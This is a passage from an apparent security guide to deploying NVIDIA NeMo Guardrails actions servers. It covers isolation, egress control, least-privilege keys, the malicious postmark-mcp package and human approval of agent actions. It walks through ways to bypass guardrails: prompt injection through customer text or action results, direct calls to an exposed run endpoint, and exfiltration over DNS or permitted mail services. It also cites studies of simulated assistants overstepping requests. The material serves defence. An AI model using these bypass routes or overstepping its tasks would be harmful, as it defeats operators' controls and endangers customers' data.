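NVIDIA documents two endpoints, which are addresses where the server accepts requests. A GET request to `/v1/actions/list` returns the names of the available actions, and a POST request to `/v1/actions/run` runs one of them. When a customer of the furniture shop reports an injury, the guardrails server would send something like this:

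```json
{
  "action_name": "email_supervisor",
  "action_parameters": {
    "text": "A bookcase fell on my son this morning."
  }
}
```

The actions server finds the requested function and runs it with the text it receives. It then returns a result and a status of `success` or `failed`. In NVIDIA's example, a Wolfram Alpha query for the largest prime factor of 1024 returns `success` and "2".

The documented request has only those two fields, so it doesn't include who wrote the message, which rail called the action or what the other checks found. NVIDIA's security guidelines say that a service should act with the user's permissions, but the actions server can't do that unless the developer adds the user's identity to the parameters. Even then, it has to trust the guardrails server to supply the correct identity.

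### Which actions stay in the guardrails server

Some actions still run in the guardrails server even when an operator has set `actions_server_url`. According to NVIDIA's *Creating Custom Actions*, an action always runs locally if a developer marks it with `is_system_action=True`. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.actions.actions* shows that this flag is false by default and that the `@action` tag stores it as metadata on the function. The runtime method that gets an action's result takes this metadata as input, and NVIDIA describes the method as handling both the actions server and system actions.

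The flag is for actions that need the special parameters, which the framework supplies only to local actions. A run request is text, so it can't carry a live connection to a model.

In the furniture shop, `check_complaint` uses the guardrails server's model, so it needs the flag. `email_supervisor` takes only text, so it can move to the actions server. NVIDIA's sample code also sets the flag on functions that read the conversation's context and omits it from those that call outside services.

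Suppose the supervisor asks for the whole conversation in each alert. The easiest way to include it is to add the flag to `email_supervisor` and read the history from the context, but this moves the email code, and the password it needs, back into the guardrails server, even though the line in the flow looks the same. It would be safer to have the flow pass the few details the supervisor needs as parameters.

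The opposite mistake is to leave the flag off an internal check. One of NVIDIA's samples only confirms that a message isn't empty, and because it has no flag, it would run on the actions server. That adds a network call to every message and lets an attacker who breaks into the actions server through the email code make the check approve anything. Functions that return a verdict should normally have the flag, and functions that contact the outside world should not.

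### Whether the guardrails server still loads the action files

Even if an action runs on a separate actions server, the guardrails server may still load the file that contains it, which would run any code outside the file's functions.

In release 0.21.0, any password used by `config.py`, the file that holds a developer's set-up code, stays in the guardrails server even if the actions run elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails* shows that the framework runs this file whenever it creates a set of rails, without checking for an actions server. NVIDIA suggests using the file to open shared resources, such as a database connection.

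The guardrails server probably still loads `actions.py` when an operator uses an actions server, though the evidence for this is less direct. NVIDIA's description of how the framework loads the file mentions no exception for this case, and the 0.21.0 code passes the configuration to the runtime without checking the actions server setting. For Colang 2, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.runtime* describes one method as running "the locally registered action", which suggests that the guardrails server keeps its own register of actions.

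NVIDIA has since released versions up to 0.24.1, and the current dispatcher imports most built-in actions only when needed. This reduces unused code in the guardrails server, but the dispatcher still loads every action in a developer's own `actions.py`.

An operator can test whether the guardrails server also loads `actions.py` by adding a line to the file, outside any function, that writes a message to the log. The operator then starts both servers and checks which logs contain the message. If it appears in the guardrails server's log, a malicious library that `actions.py` imports could run code there too.

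The obvious remedy is to keep outward actions in a folder that only the actions server can read. NVIDIA's instructions include an example that starts the actions server from its own folder. The operator should then test that the flows can still call the actions. If the guardrails server needs a local function with the same name, the developer can write a substitute that imports nothing and raises an error if it runs. The error would also alert the operator if someone accidentally removed the `actions_server_url` line.

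### What the move protects

If the email function still has the template mistake that lets a customer run code, that code could read the mail password and the text of recent alerts, even on a properly separated actions server. It couldn't read the model key, the rails or other customers' conversations, and it couldn't replace `check_complaint`.

Those gains depend on what the operator removes from the guardrails server. The address setting changes where the framework sends requests, but it doesn't delete the mail password from the guardrails server's environment. A company that starts both servers from one shared settings file gives both every key in that file.

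Once the email and chat actions have moved, the guardrails server no longer needs to contact the mail or automation service, so the operator can also block its access to both. An attacker who breaks into the guardrails server could then send email only through the functions that the actions server offers.

A separate server also limits the damage from a crash. If an action uses up all the server's memory, the other actions crash too, but the rails keep running. The bot may still stall, because the shop's flow uses Colang 1.0, in which a flow waits for each action to finish. NVIDIA's option for running an action in the background works only in Colang 2. A slow mail service would therefore delay the customer's reply whether or not the email function ran on a separate server.

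NVIDIA lists easier updates as another benefit, since a developer can change an action without redeploying the main service. This helps when a mail library needs an urgent fix. But someone can also change what `email_supervisor` does without touching the flow that calls it, so reviewers need to see changes in both places.

The actions on the new server still share a process, so a flaw in `post_to_team_chat` could expose the mail password, just as it could before the move. If several bots use the same actions server, a flaw in one bot's action could also expose another bot's keys. NVIDIA presents sharing a server as an advantage because it centralises management.

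The setting holds only one server address, so the shop can't use it to give each action its own server. It could instead reduce each action to a few lines that call a small internal service, and give each service only its own key. This design resembles the internal APIs in NVIDIA's security guidelines, but it gives a small team more services to maintain.

### Two servers on one machine

NVIDIA's complete example runs both servers on the same computer, with the guardrails server on port 8000 and the actions server on port 8001. This is convenient for testing but adds little security if both run under the same account.

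The account a process runs under largely determines which files and programs it may access. On Linux, a process can usually read the environment variables that another process under the same account started with, and these may include the model key. It can also stop that process or edit files the account owns, which could include the rails. On some machines, it can also use debugging tools to read the other process's memory.

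Giving each server its own account blocks most of these routes and takes very little effort. Neither account should have administrative rights or be able to read the other's settings file.

### Who can reach the run endpoint

A separate actions server has its own address for requesting actions, so an outsider who reaches it can bypass the rails. That address doesn't exist when actions run inside the guardrails server.

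NVIDIA's sample requests use plain HTTP and contain no key. This is reasonable on a single test machine. But if the requests travel between two machines, anyone who can watch the traffic could read customers' complaints, and anyone who can reach the port could send their own requests.

An intruder would probably begin with the list endpoint. It returns action names without their parameters, but parameters like `text` and `recipient` aren't hard to guess. The server also has a documentation page at `/docs`, built with Swagger UI. Such pages normally include a form for sending test requests, so the intruder might need only a browser.

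An attacker could reach the actions server through a flaw in another program on the company's network. If that program fetches any web address a stranger supplies, as LangChain's `APIChain` did, the attacker could use it to fetch the server's list of actions. To run an action, the attacker would also have to make the program send a POST request, which is harder in many programs.

The list may contain more actions than the operator expects, because at startup the actions server registers its predefined actions and every action it finds in Python files in the current folder and its subfolders. According to NVIDIA, the only Python file the framework currently skips when looking for actions is `__init__.py`, which marks a folder as a Python package. An old copy of `email_supervisor` that accepts any recipient could therefore become available if someone left it in a subfolder, even if no flow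 uses it.

The actions server's folder should contain only the files the server needs. One NVIDIA example starts the server with the guardrails configuration folder, which mixes the two sets of files again. At each release, a script can compare the server's list of actions with the list the operator expects and stop the release if they differ.

For production, NVIDIA tells operators to put the actions server in a separate network segment and add authentication. It also recommends limiting resources, keeping detailed logs, and monitoring how long actions take and how often they fail. A sudden rise in failures might mean an outsider is guessing parameters.

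NVIDIA doesn't prescribe a form of authentication, and its sample configuration gives the actions server's address but no key. One option is mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. A small proxy (a program that relays traffic) beside each server can handle the certificates without any change to the framework.

Authentication shows which machine sent a request but not what caused it. If a customer's text leads the model to choose the wrong recipient, the request still comes from the real guardrails server with a valid certificate, so the actions server sends the email and returns `success`. An attacker who runs code in the guardrails server can also use its certificate to send requests that the actions server will accept. A separate actions server therefore helps protect the guardrails server from the actions it triggers, but does much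 less to prevent harmful requests from the guardrails server.

An attacker who controls the actions server can also return any result. If a flow puts that result into a prompt, the attacker may be able to inject instructions into the model. The shop's flow avoids this because it doesn't use what `email_supervisor` returns.

### Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines

Operators can confine an actions server in several ways besides using separate accounts. These methods differ mainly in how much an attacker has to break to get out.

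The kernel is the core part of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. Every barrier described here restricts those calls or changes which kernel handles them.

A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. It is easy to set up and would keep the email code away from the guardrails server's files. But all the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let an attacker out. Careless settings often provide an easier way out. Some operators run a container in privileged mode, which removes many of its restrictions, or give it access to Docker's control socket, which lets it start new containers with access to the whole machine.

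A system-call filter blocks calls that a program doesn't need. For an email function, these include calls that load kernel modules or attach a debugger. The filter leaves an attacker fewer kernel flaws to exploit, but permitted calls still go to the shared kernel, so it strengthens a container but doesn't replace one. Linux's standard filter can also block all network connections, but it can't read the destination address, so it can't allow connections to the mail service while blocking the rest.

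Google's gVisor goes further by putting a second, smaller kernel between the program and the real kernel. The smaller kernel handles most system calls itself, which slows some programs and keeps others from working properly.

A lightweight virtual machine, such as one that runs on Amazon's Firecracker, has its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. This kind of isolation is generally the strongest of these barriers, although hypervisors have flaws too. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and takes longer to start, but an actions server runs continuously, so the start-up time hardly matters.

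This ranking is based on how much software an attacker would have to defeat, not on measured escape rates. A well-configured container may be safer than a virtual machine with access to the company's whole network.

For a short email function that a colleague has reviewed, a container that runs under an ordinary account with a system-call filter is a sensible choice. The case for a virtual machine is much stronger if an action opens customers' attachments or runs code that a model wrote, because the operator should expect hostile code to run there sooner or later. Neither barrier prevents misuse of the email function, since it can send messages from inside a container or a virtual machine.

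### Controlling outgoing connections

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can reach. The shop's email code needs to reach only its mail service, so its container's allow-list could contain a single destination. The guardrails server's list would contain the model provider, the document store and the actions server.

The operator should enforce these lists outside the container, with a firewall or a proxy. Unlike the rules in the framework's web client, a firewall still applies when an action opens its own connection. It stops an attacker who runs code in the email action from downloading more tools or sending the mail password directly to their own server.

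DNS lookups are one outgoing route that is easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a service by name, it asks a DNS server for the matching numerical address. An attacker can hide data in a request for an invented name under a domain they own, and the request may reach their own DNS server. The operator can prevent this by letting the container look up only the names on its list.

Internal addresses need rules as well. Many cloud machines have an address where programs can collect temporary keys for the machine's cloud account. A list that covers only the public internet might leave that address reachable, along with the company's databases and the guardrails server.

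The hardest gap to close is a permitted service that can pass data on. An attacker with the mail password can email stolen text to themselves through the shop's own provider, and the firewall allows this because it is a normal connection to a permitted address. EchoLeak used a similar gap in Microsoft's allow-list. `post_to_team_chat` is riskier than the email action in this respect, because its automation service might be able to forward data to thousands of other applications.

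Egress control also suits some actions better than others. A web-scraping action may need to reach almost any site, so a short allow-list would make it useless. If the scraper shares a container with the email function, both get the same broad access, which is another reason to run them as separate internal services.

### Four deployments of the email action

The benefits are easiest to compare for a single action. Suppose `email_supervisor` takes a recipient and a message, and uses a password that allows it to send email to anyone. In the last deployment, a mail relay outside the container holds the password and refuses any address that isn't on a fixed staff list. Assume also that the actions server has no other actions and that an intruder has already got past any authentication.

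| Deployment | Someone misuses an email request | An attacker runs code inside the action | An outsider reaches the run endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the guardrails server | The email goes to whatever address the request contains | They get the mail password, model key, rails and current conversations | Not possible, since there is no run endpoint |
| Second process on the same machine, same account | No change | They get the mail password, and can probably reach the other keys and the rails through the shared account | They can email anyone from the shop's account |
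| Separate container with its own account and egress control | No change | They get the mail password and the text of alerts, and can email anyone, but need another flaw to reach the guardrails server's secrets | They can email anyone from the shop's account |
| The same container, with a relay that accepts only fixed recipients | The email reaches only listed staff, though its text may deceive them | They can see the text of alerts and send false ones to listed staff | They can flood listed staff with false alerts |

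Moving the code to a separate actions server does not prevent misuse of email unless something also limits the recipients. The mail relay that enforces this limit has to be outside the container that runs the action, because an attacker who ran code in the action could bypass a recipient list kept in the action's own code.

Running the actions server as a second process on the same machine protects surprisingly little. Most of the guardrails server's secrets remain within reach, and the operator has a new endpoint to defend. A small company that followed NVIDIA's example and did nothing more could end up less secure than with everything in one process, especially if other machines could reach port 8001. Using separate accounts, requiring authentication and closing the port to other machines would fix most of these problems.

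If the shop can make only one improvement this month, the relay is probably the best choice. It works without an actions server, because an email function inside the guardrails server can use it too. A flaw in that function would still expose the model key and the conversations, but neither a customer nor an attacker could use the function to email strangers in the shop's name. The container is the next step, and it becomes urgent if the shop adds actions that handle attachments or depend on unreviewed libraries.

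## Limiting what each tool can do and for whom

The shop's mail relay is useful because it can email only people on the staff list, whatever request it receives. This is an example of least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Operators can apply it by limiting what an action's keys give access to, what inputs the action accepts and who can trigger it.

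### NVIDIA's internal interface, step by step

NVIDIA's security guidelines put a small program, the internal API, between the model and each outside service. Suppose the shop lets logged-in customers ask the bot to email them a transcript of an earlier chat. The request would go through seven steps:

1. The model writes text asking for a tool, such as `send_transcript` with a chat number. It never sees a key, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal one.
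2. A dispatcher finds the request in the model's text, extracts the tool's name and parameters, and attaches the customer's identity. That identity comes from the shop's login system, so the model can't pretend to act for somebody else.
3. The internal API checks that this customer may have this transcript, which stops people from requesting other customers' chats.
4. The internal API validates the inputs. If a chat number must be eight digits, a database command or a second email address will fail.
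5. The internal API adds the key and sends the request to a web address written into its code. This prevents the model from redirecting the request to an attacker's server.
6. The internal API checks the reply for leaked keys, private information and anything else the service shouldn't have returned.
7. The dispatcher adds the result to the model's prompt, and the model tells the customer that the transcript is on its way.

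When a developer's flow calls the tool, the `execute` line replaces the model's request. The later steps are still needed because the values in that line may come from a customer.

The sixth step works best when the reply has a narrow format. If a mail service should return only "sent" or "failed", the internal API can discard everything else, including any prompt injection. A web page is much harder to check. The toolkit includes a small function that does part of this job by testing whether a reply contains any of a set of keys, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.validation.filter_secrets*.

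NVIDIA also wants to stop customers from discovering tools by trial and error. If a customer lacks permission to use a tool, the dispatcher should continue as if the model had never requested it. For other failures, it should return a vague message that doesn't name the service. This slows an attacker down, but the permission check still has to work once the attacker guesses a tool's name.

One reason NVIDIA gives for separating the internal API from the dispatcher is that it keeps the rules for a service beside the code that calls it. A developer who writes another flow for the same tool then can't accidentally leave out the checks. NeMo's execution rails can check the same inputs, but they are part of the guardrails server, so a request sent straight to the actions server would bypass them.

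### What to validate

Developers sometimes check what the user typed but trust the parameters the model produced. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists this as a mistake and attributes it to the assumption that a model can't generate malformed output. It recommends checks at several layers and limits on how long a tool runs, how much memory it uses and how much data it returns.

Some values shouldn't come from the model. LangChain lets developers mark tool inputs, such as a user ID, so that the model can't supply them. The same approach suits the address a transcript is sent to. If the internal API looks up that address in the customer's account, someone who manipulates the model can at most send customers their own transcripts.

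A simple length check also wouldn't stop a customer from adding hidden recipients to an email. A raw email starts with a list of header lines, and one of them can name people who receive a hidden copy. If a function pastes a customer's text into the subject without checking it, anything after a line break can become a new header. The customer could use this to copy the email to themselves. The function should therefore reject line breaks in the subject and address fields.

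### Keys with fewer permissions

Input checks are code, so they can have flaws like the template mistake in the shop's email function. A narrow key still limits an attacker who gets past the checks, because the provider enforces the key's limits on its own computers.

| Service | Narrow access | Broad access | What the broad access adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.send`, which can send email but not read it | `gmail.modify`, which can also read and change the mailbox | Customers' replies, old alerts and password-reset emails |
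| Slack | An incoming webhook, a secret web address for posting to one channel | A token with `chat:write.public` and `channels:history` | Posts to any public channel, and past messages from the channels the app has joined |
| Automation service | A webhook that starts one named automation | A key for the whole account | Every other automation and connected application that the key covers |

Permission to read is often the most dangerous part of an email key. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an attacker who can read the shop's mailbox may be able to take over its other accounts. An alert function never needs to read email, but if it logs in with an ordinary mailbox password, it can usually read everything.

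Providers don't always offer a permission that matches the job. An operator might want a bot to write drafts for a person to send, but Gmail has no permission for drafts alone. The `gmail.compose` permission allows both drafting and sending. The `gmail.send` permission doesn't restrict who receives the email, so the shop would still need the relay.

Anyone who learns the address of a Slack webhook can post to its channel, and a program that has only the webhook can't delete a mistaken post. For short alerts to staff, these are minor drawbacks compared with the risk of a token that can read the company's conversations.

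With the old Zapier connector behind NeMo's wrapper, a key covers the actions that its owner has chosen to expose, according to LangChain's *ZapierNLAWrapper*. An owner who exposes only a chat post therefore gets a fairly narrow key. But an action requires only instructions in ordinary English, and an AI guesses any other field that the developer leaves out. If the developer doesn't specify the channel, the text of an alert might influence where it goes. With a webhook, the operator can set the channel inside the automation itself. Anyone who can edit the automation can then redirect alerts, so the shop should restrict that access as well.

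### Where the key is stored

A key with narrow permissions is safer still if little other code can read it. NeMo's built-in Wolfram Alpha action follows half of NVIDIA's advice. The caller supplies only the question, and the web address is set in the action's own file, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.math*. But the application ID is also set there, where any other code in the process can read it.

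Red Hat packages NeMo Guardrails as part of OpenShift AI, its platform for running models. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* tells operators to keep keys in the platform's secret store and refer to them by name, so that the keys don't appear in configuration files. Its sample token for reaching a model expires after 336 hours (two weeks) and belongs to an account with a "view" role, which limits what a thief could do with the token and for how long.

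An action can still read the token in the secret store, because the platform passes the token to the guardrails container as an environment variable and the sample custom action runs in that container. If the shop added its mail key in the same way, every action in the container could read that key too.

### Who may trigger an alert

NVIDIA's permission check suits the transcript request, because the customer is asking for their own transcript. It doesn't suit the complaint alert, which uses the shop's mail account and which the customer may not want. If the internal API checked the customer's permission, it would reject every alert. The shop could give every visitor permission to email the supervisor, but then the check wouldn't stop anyone.

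It helps to separate the authority an action uses from the conditions under which it runs. The alert uses the shop's authority, so the rail should have its own identity. NVIDIA similarly suggests giving an internal service role (an account for a program) the authority to make lasting changes. The shop could create a role that can only send complaint alerts and let only the `escalate serious complaint` flow use it. The internal API would then reject any call to `email_supervisor` from a step the model generated elsewhere in the conversation.

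The developer would have to build part of this restriction, because a standard request to NVIDIA's actions server doesn't identify the flow that sent it. The restriction would help against a customer who manipulates the model, but it would do little against an attacker who runs code in the guardrails server, since that attacker could label a request as coming from a permitted flow.

The conditions for sending an alert are harder to choose. The shop could allow one alert per conversation and accept only complaints typed into the chat, so that a planted document couldn't trigger an alert. It could also ask for an order number and put complaints that match an order at the top of the supervisor's list. But it shouldn't require the number, because the injured person may have been a guest in a customer's home.

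Developers can also use the operator's authority by accident. The old Zapier connector accepts either an API key or an access token from OAuth, a standard that lets people grant an application access to their accounts without sharing a password. LangChain tells developers to use OAuth when an application needs its end users' own Zapier accounts. The connector uses the token if it has both, but if the application failed to supply a customer's token and a developer's key was present, the request could go out with the developer's access. An internal API for customers' accounts should have no developer key to fall back on.

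### NeMo's 50-character limit

NVIDIA describes the ten ready-made wrappers in NeMo Guardrails as "safer versions" of LangChain's tools. Their module, *nemoguardrails.integrations.langchain.actions.safetools*, limits queries and locations to 50 characters each.

The toolkit has a few general checks that an action can use. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.validation.base* lists two for inputs, length and quoting. Quoting normally means encoding special characters so that they can't change the structure of a web address. For replies, an action can check the length, filter IP addresses and detect the stock answer that a LangChain tool gives when it finds nothing.

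The reference pages don't specify which of these checks each wrapper applies, so a "safer" wrapper may not apply all of them. An operator should read the source code of the installed version or at least send a 51-character query to see whether the wrapper rejects it.

Even when it works, a length limit controls only how much text gets through. A 50-character limit would block a reasonable search like "Can polyurethane foam in a sofa cause asthma in children?", which has 57 characters, but allow "Email our customer list to eve@example.com", which has 42. The second text is harmless as a search query but could be dangerous as an instruction to an automation service that accepts ordinary English. None of the listed checks covers who will receive the data or whether the user is allowed to request the action.

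Short length limits are still useful because they leave less room for an elaborate prompt injection or a large amount of stolen data, and they take very little computation to enforce. They work best on values that are naturally short, such as a city name or an order number.

### A narrower email tool

The shop's original `email_supervisor` accepted any text. A safer version accepts only a case number, which the shop's complaints system creates when it saves the customer's message:

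```python
import re
from nemoguardrails.actions import action

BODY = (
    "The chatbot has flagged a serious complaint. "
    "Search for case {case_id} in the complaints system."
)

@action(name="email_supervisor")
async def email_supervisor(case_id: str):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"C[0-9]{8}", case_id):
        raise ValueError("Invalid case number")
    return await send_via_relay(BODY.format(case_id=case_id))
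```

The function has no parameter for a recipient, a subject or an attachment. The only part of the email that varies is a nine-character case number, and the function rejects anything that isn't the letter C followed by eight digits. `send_via_relay` passes the finished text to the relay, which holds the mail key and applies its own rules:

- The email goes to the supervisor's address, with no copies to anyone else.
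- It is plain text of at most 200 characters.
- It contains no attachments or web addresses.

The relay repeats some of the function's checks in case an attacker runs code in the action. Leaving links out of alerts also makes a fake alert with a link to a sign-in page easier to spot, if the supervisor knows that real alerts never contain links. Without a link, though, the supervisor has to open the complaints system and search for the case.

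The supervisor may find this too slow and ask for the first 150 characters of each complaint. That would help them judge urgency from a phone, but it would again let strangers write part of the email. Links are hard to remove reliably, as EchoLeak showed, and many email programs turn even a bare "example.com" into a link. Even without links, 150 characters is enough for "IT dept: call this number to keep your account" and a phone number. Labeling each complaint from a short list of categories, such as injury or legal threat, would give the supervisor most of the same help without any free text.

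Several attacks would still be possible. A customer could trigger an alert by reporting a made-up injury, and a flood of such alerts would make a real one hard to notice.

The complaints system still holds the customer's text, labelled as a customer's words. An AI assistant that summarises the day's cases might follow instructions in that text despite the label, so the shop would need to protect that assistant from prompt injection separately.

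Saving the complaint adds another action, which has its own key. If that key can also read complaints, an attacker who steals it can read every complaint the shop has stored. The key should therefore only be able to create new complaints.

An attacker who runs code in the action can still send the supervisor false alerts with invented case numbers.

### When the tool itself is malicious

All these checks depend on the code that sends the email behaving as the developer expects. That code often comes from a third-party library, which handles the message after the input checks have finished.

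Postmark, a service that companies use to send automated email, had published code on GitHub for an MCP server that lets AI assistants send email through Postmark. It had not published the server on npm, a public repository for JavaScript packages. Another developer copied the code and published it there as `postmark-mcp`. In September 2025, the security company Koi discovered that the copy was stealing email.

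Koi found nothing wrong with versions up to 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The assistant received only confirmation that the email had gone out. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists the package as malicious from that version. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but this didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

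The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 a day is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week. It assumes that about 300 organisations were using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads before the removal at 1,643, so the weekly rate can't have lasted long. Some of those downloads may have been of the harmless versions.

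Koi describes a tool that developers relied on in their daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have kept the package out.

`postmark-mcp` was a tool for AI assistants and had no connection with guardrails, but a guardrail action could depend on a similar library. If the shop's original `email_supervisor had used one, most of the protections described so far would have failed. A send-only key would have allowed the copies, because the library needed permission to send email. The input checks would have missed the extra recipient, because the library added it. A firewall that allowed only the mail provider would also have let the copies through, because they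 went out through that provider like any other email.

The relay would have blocked the copies if it checked the full delivery list. Blind-copy recipients are hidden from other readers of an email, so a relay that read only the "To" line would have missed them. Even without the relay, the fixed template would have reduced the damage, because the thief would have received case numbers but no complaints.

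Operators can lower the risk further by pinning the version of each library and reading the changes before they upgrade. With `postmark-mcp`, they would have had to review one added line. They should also check the provider's own documentation for the official package. That would have shown that `postmark-mcp` was an unofficial copy, because Postmark hadn't released its own version on npm.

Checking a package's publisher doesn't rule out malicious code, as the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 showed. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) recorded three malicious versions of an MCP server package from Postman, an API-testing software company unrelated to Postmark. The record links to reports on Shai-Hulud, an attack that compromised packages from several well-known organisations. Waiting before each upgrade might have revealed the problem, if somebody else had noticed the malicious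 code first.

### Checking tool calls at a gateway

A company with many AI agents can send all their tool calls through a gateway, a program between the agents and the tools that applies the same rules to each call. The company then doesn't have to rely on every team to write careful checks.

Red Hat has connected NeMo Guardrails to a gateway for MCP tools. When an agent calls a tool, a plugin in the gateway intercepts the request and sends it to NeMo Guardrails to check before it reaches the tool. A second plugin handles the tool's reply. Because NeMo Guardrails only checks the traffic, it doesn't need the keys it would need to run the tools itself.

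The rules still have to suit the tool. Red Hat lists leaks of personal data, prompt injection and unsafe content as the problems the integration addresses, but some detectors for these problems don't suit email. In one of Red Hat's sample configurations for chat messages, a rail blocks any text that contains an email address or a person's name. The same rail on an email tool might block every call, since each one includes a recipient's address. A rule that allows only listed recipients would be more useful and wouldn't depend on a detector classifying text correctly.

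A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. The shop's `email_supervisor` is an ordinary Python function that contacts the relay directly, so its requests would bypass the gateway. For the gateway to check them, the developer would have to offer the function as an MCP tool and make the flow call it through the gateway. The gateway also wouldn't have detected the extra recipient that `postmark-mcp` added, because the tool added it after receiving the request.

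Red Hat labels the integration a Technology Preview and doesn't recommend it for production. If an operator setting it up names the part of the cluster to search but not the gateway, the software uses the first gateway it finds there, which may be the wrong one. The software also reports separately whether it has found the gateway and the plugins, so an operator who sees only that the gateway is running could wrongly assume that NeMo Guardrails is checking the calls.

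The furniture shop has only two fixed actions, so it has little need for a gateway and can put a small internal API in front of each service. A gateway is more useful to a company whose agents use dozens of tools from different teams. That company would also have to block its agents from contacting the tools directly, or a manipulated agent could bypass the gateway.

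## Approval, failure handling and records for actions that change things

The shop's narrower email tool can send only a fixed sentence and a case number to one supervisor. Even so, nobody can take back an email once it is sent, and the shop may later want actions with larger effects, such as reporting an injury to its insurer.

### Letting the user make the change

NVIDIA advises developers to avoid lasting changes unless the service can't work without them. Its guidelines rule out high-risk operations that the job doesn't specifically require, such as creating or deleting a database table, downloading a file or starting a process that keeps running. NVIDIA prefers an alternative design, such as the pre-filled form, where it would have the same effect.

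The shop's bot could answer a serious complaint with a link to a form that already contains the customer's description and order number. The customer would correct and submit the form. A false alarm would do little harm, because a customer who had only asked about a wobbly table would ignore the unnecessary link.

However, the form works only if the customer finishes it. A parent whose child is hurt may close the chat window, and a customer who has just threatened a member of staff won't report himself. The form therefore suits changes that the user wants, such as booking a delivery or starting a return. It is a poor substitute for the complaint alert, which is meant to tell the shop about an injury even if the customer does nothing more.

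When the software must record something itself, NVIDIA recommends tying each record to the user who requested it and carefully controlling who can read it. The shop's case numbers have only eight digits, so a bot that showed a complaint to anyone who typed its number would soon leak other people's complaints.

### Drafts, delays, approval and rate limits

Four other safeguards still let the software prepare or send the email.

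| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness | Can the bot reply within seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | The action writes an email, and a person sends it | Nobody may open the drafts folder in time | Yes |
| Delayed sending | The email waits in a queue for, say, ten minutes, and staff can cancel it | It achieves little if nobody looks at the queue | Yes |
| Human approval | A person permits or refuses each request | People approve harmful requests | Only if the request waits outside the conversation |
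| Rate limit | Software caps the number of emails an hour | A flood can use up the cap | Yes |

Approval is too slow for a rail that has to finish before the customer gets a reply. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed people who were already at a screen waiting for requests. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the screen showed. A supervisor busy with other work would take much longer. The rail should therefore save the request for a member of staff to decide later and let the bot answer in the meantime.

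A delay is useful even when nobody cancels anything. If twenty alerts arrive within ten minutes, the relay can combine them into one email that lists all twenty case numbers. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for a message about a broken bookcase but could be far too long for one about suicide.

Rate limits suit a rail best because they work immediately and without a person. The shop should cap emails but never the complaints saved in the complaints system, so that a flood can't make a real complaint disappear. For example, after ten alerts in an hour, the relay could switch to one summary every fifteen minutes. The supervisor would then get at most 14 emails in that hour.

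A rate limit with summaries is enough for the supervisor's alert. Approval would add nothing, since the supervisor would be the one giving it. But an email to the insurer leaves the company and may start a formal claim, so the supervisor should send it from a draft or approve it first.

### How well people review requests

Recent studies suggest that people approve a large share of the requests they should refuse.

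The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most approval requests in the company's programming assistant. For the supporting study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers overall caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than developers normally would, so people may catch more dangerous commands in real use.

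In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied tasks closer to the shop's. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping.

Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Nearly all of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is fairly harmless. Without that call, the rate falls to about 32%. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

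Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps. They showed 80 volunteers requests from an agent, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one case, the user had said an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so the request looked normal to anyone who didn't know where the file came from.

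| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. With 20 volunteers per screen, all the figures are rough, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

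People are also poor at noticing attacks that work through a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed one.

For the insurer's email, the approval screen should therefore show the recipient, the full text, the complaint that prompted it and a warning that nobody can recall it once it is sent. The software should send exactly the text the supervisor approved, and ask for approval again if anything changes. The customer shouldn't approve the email, because the customer may be the attacker.

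### Approval fatigue

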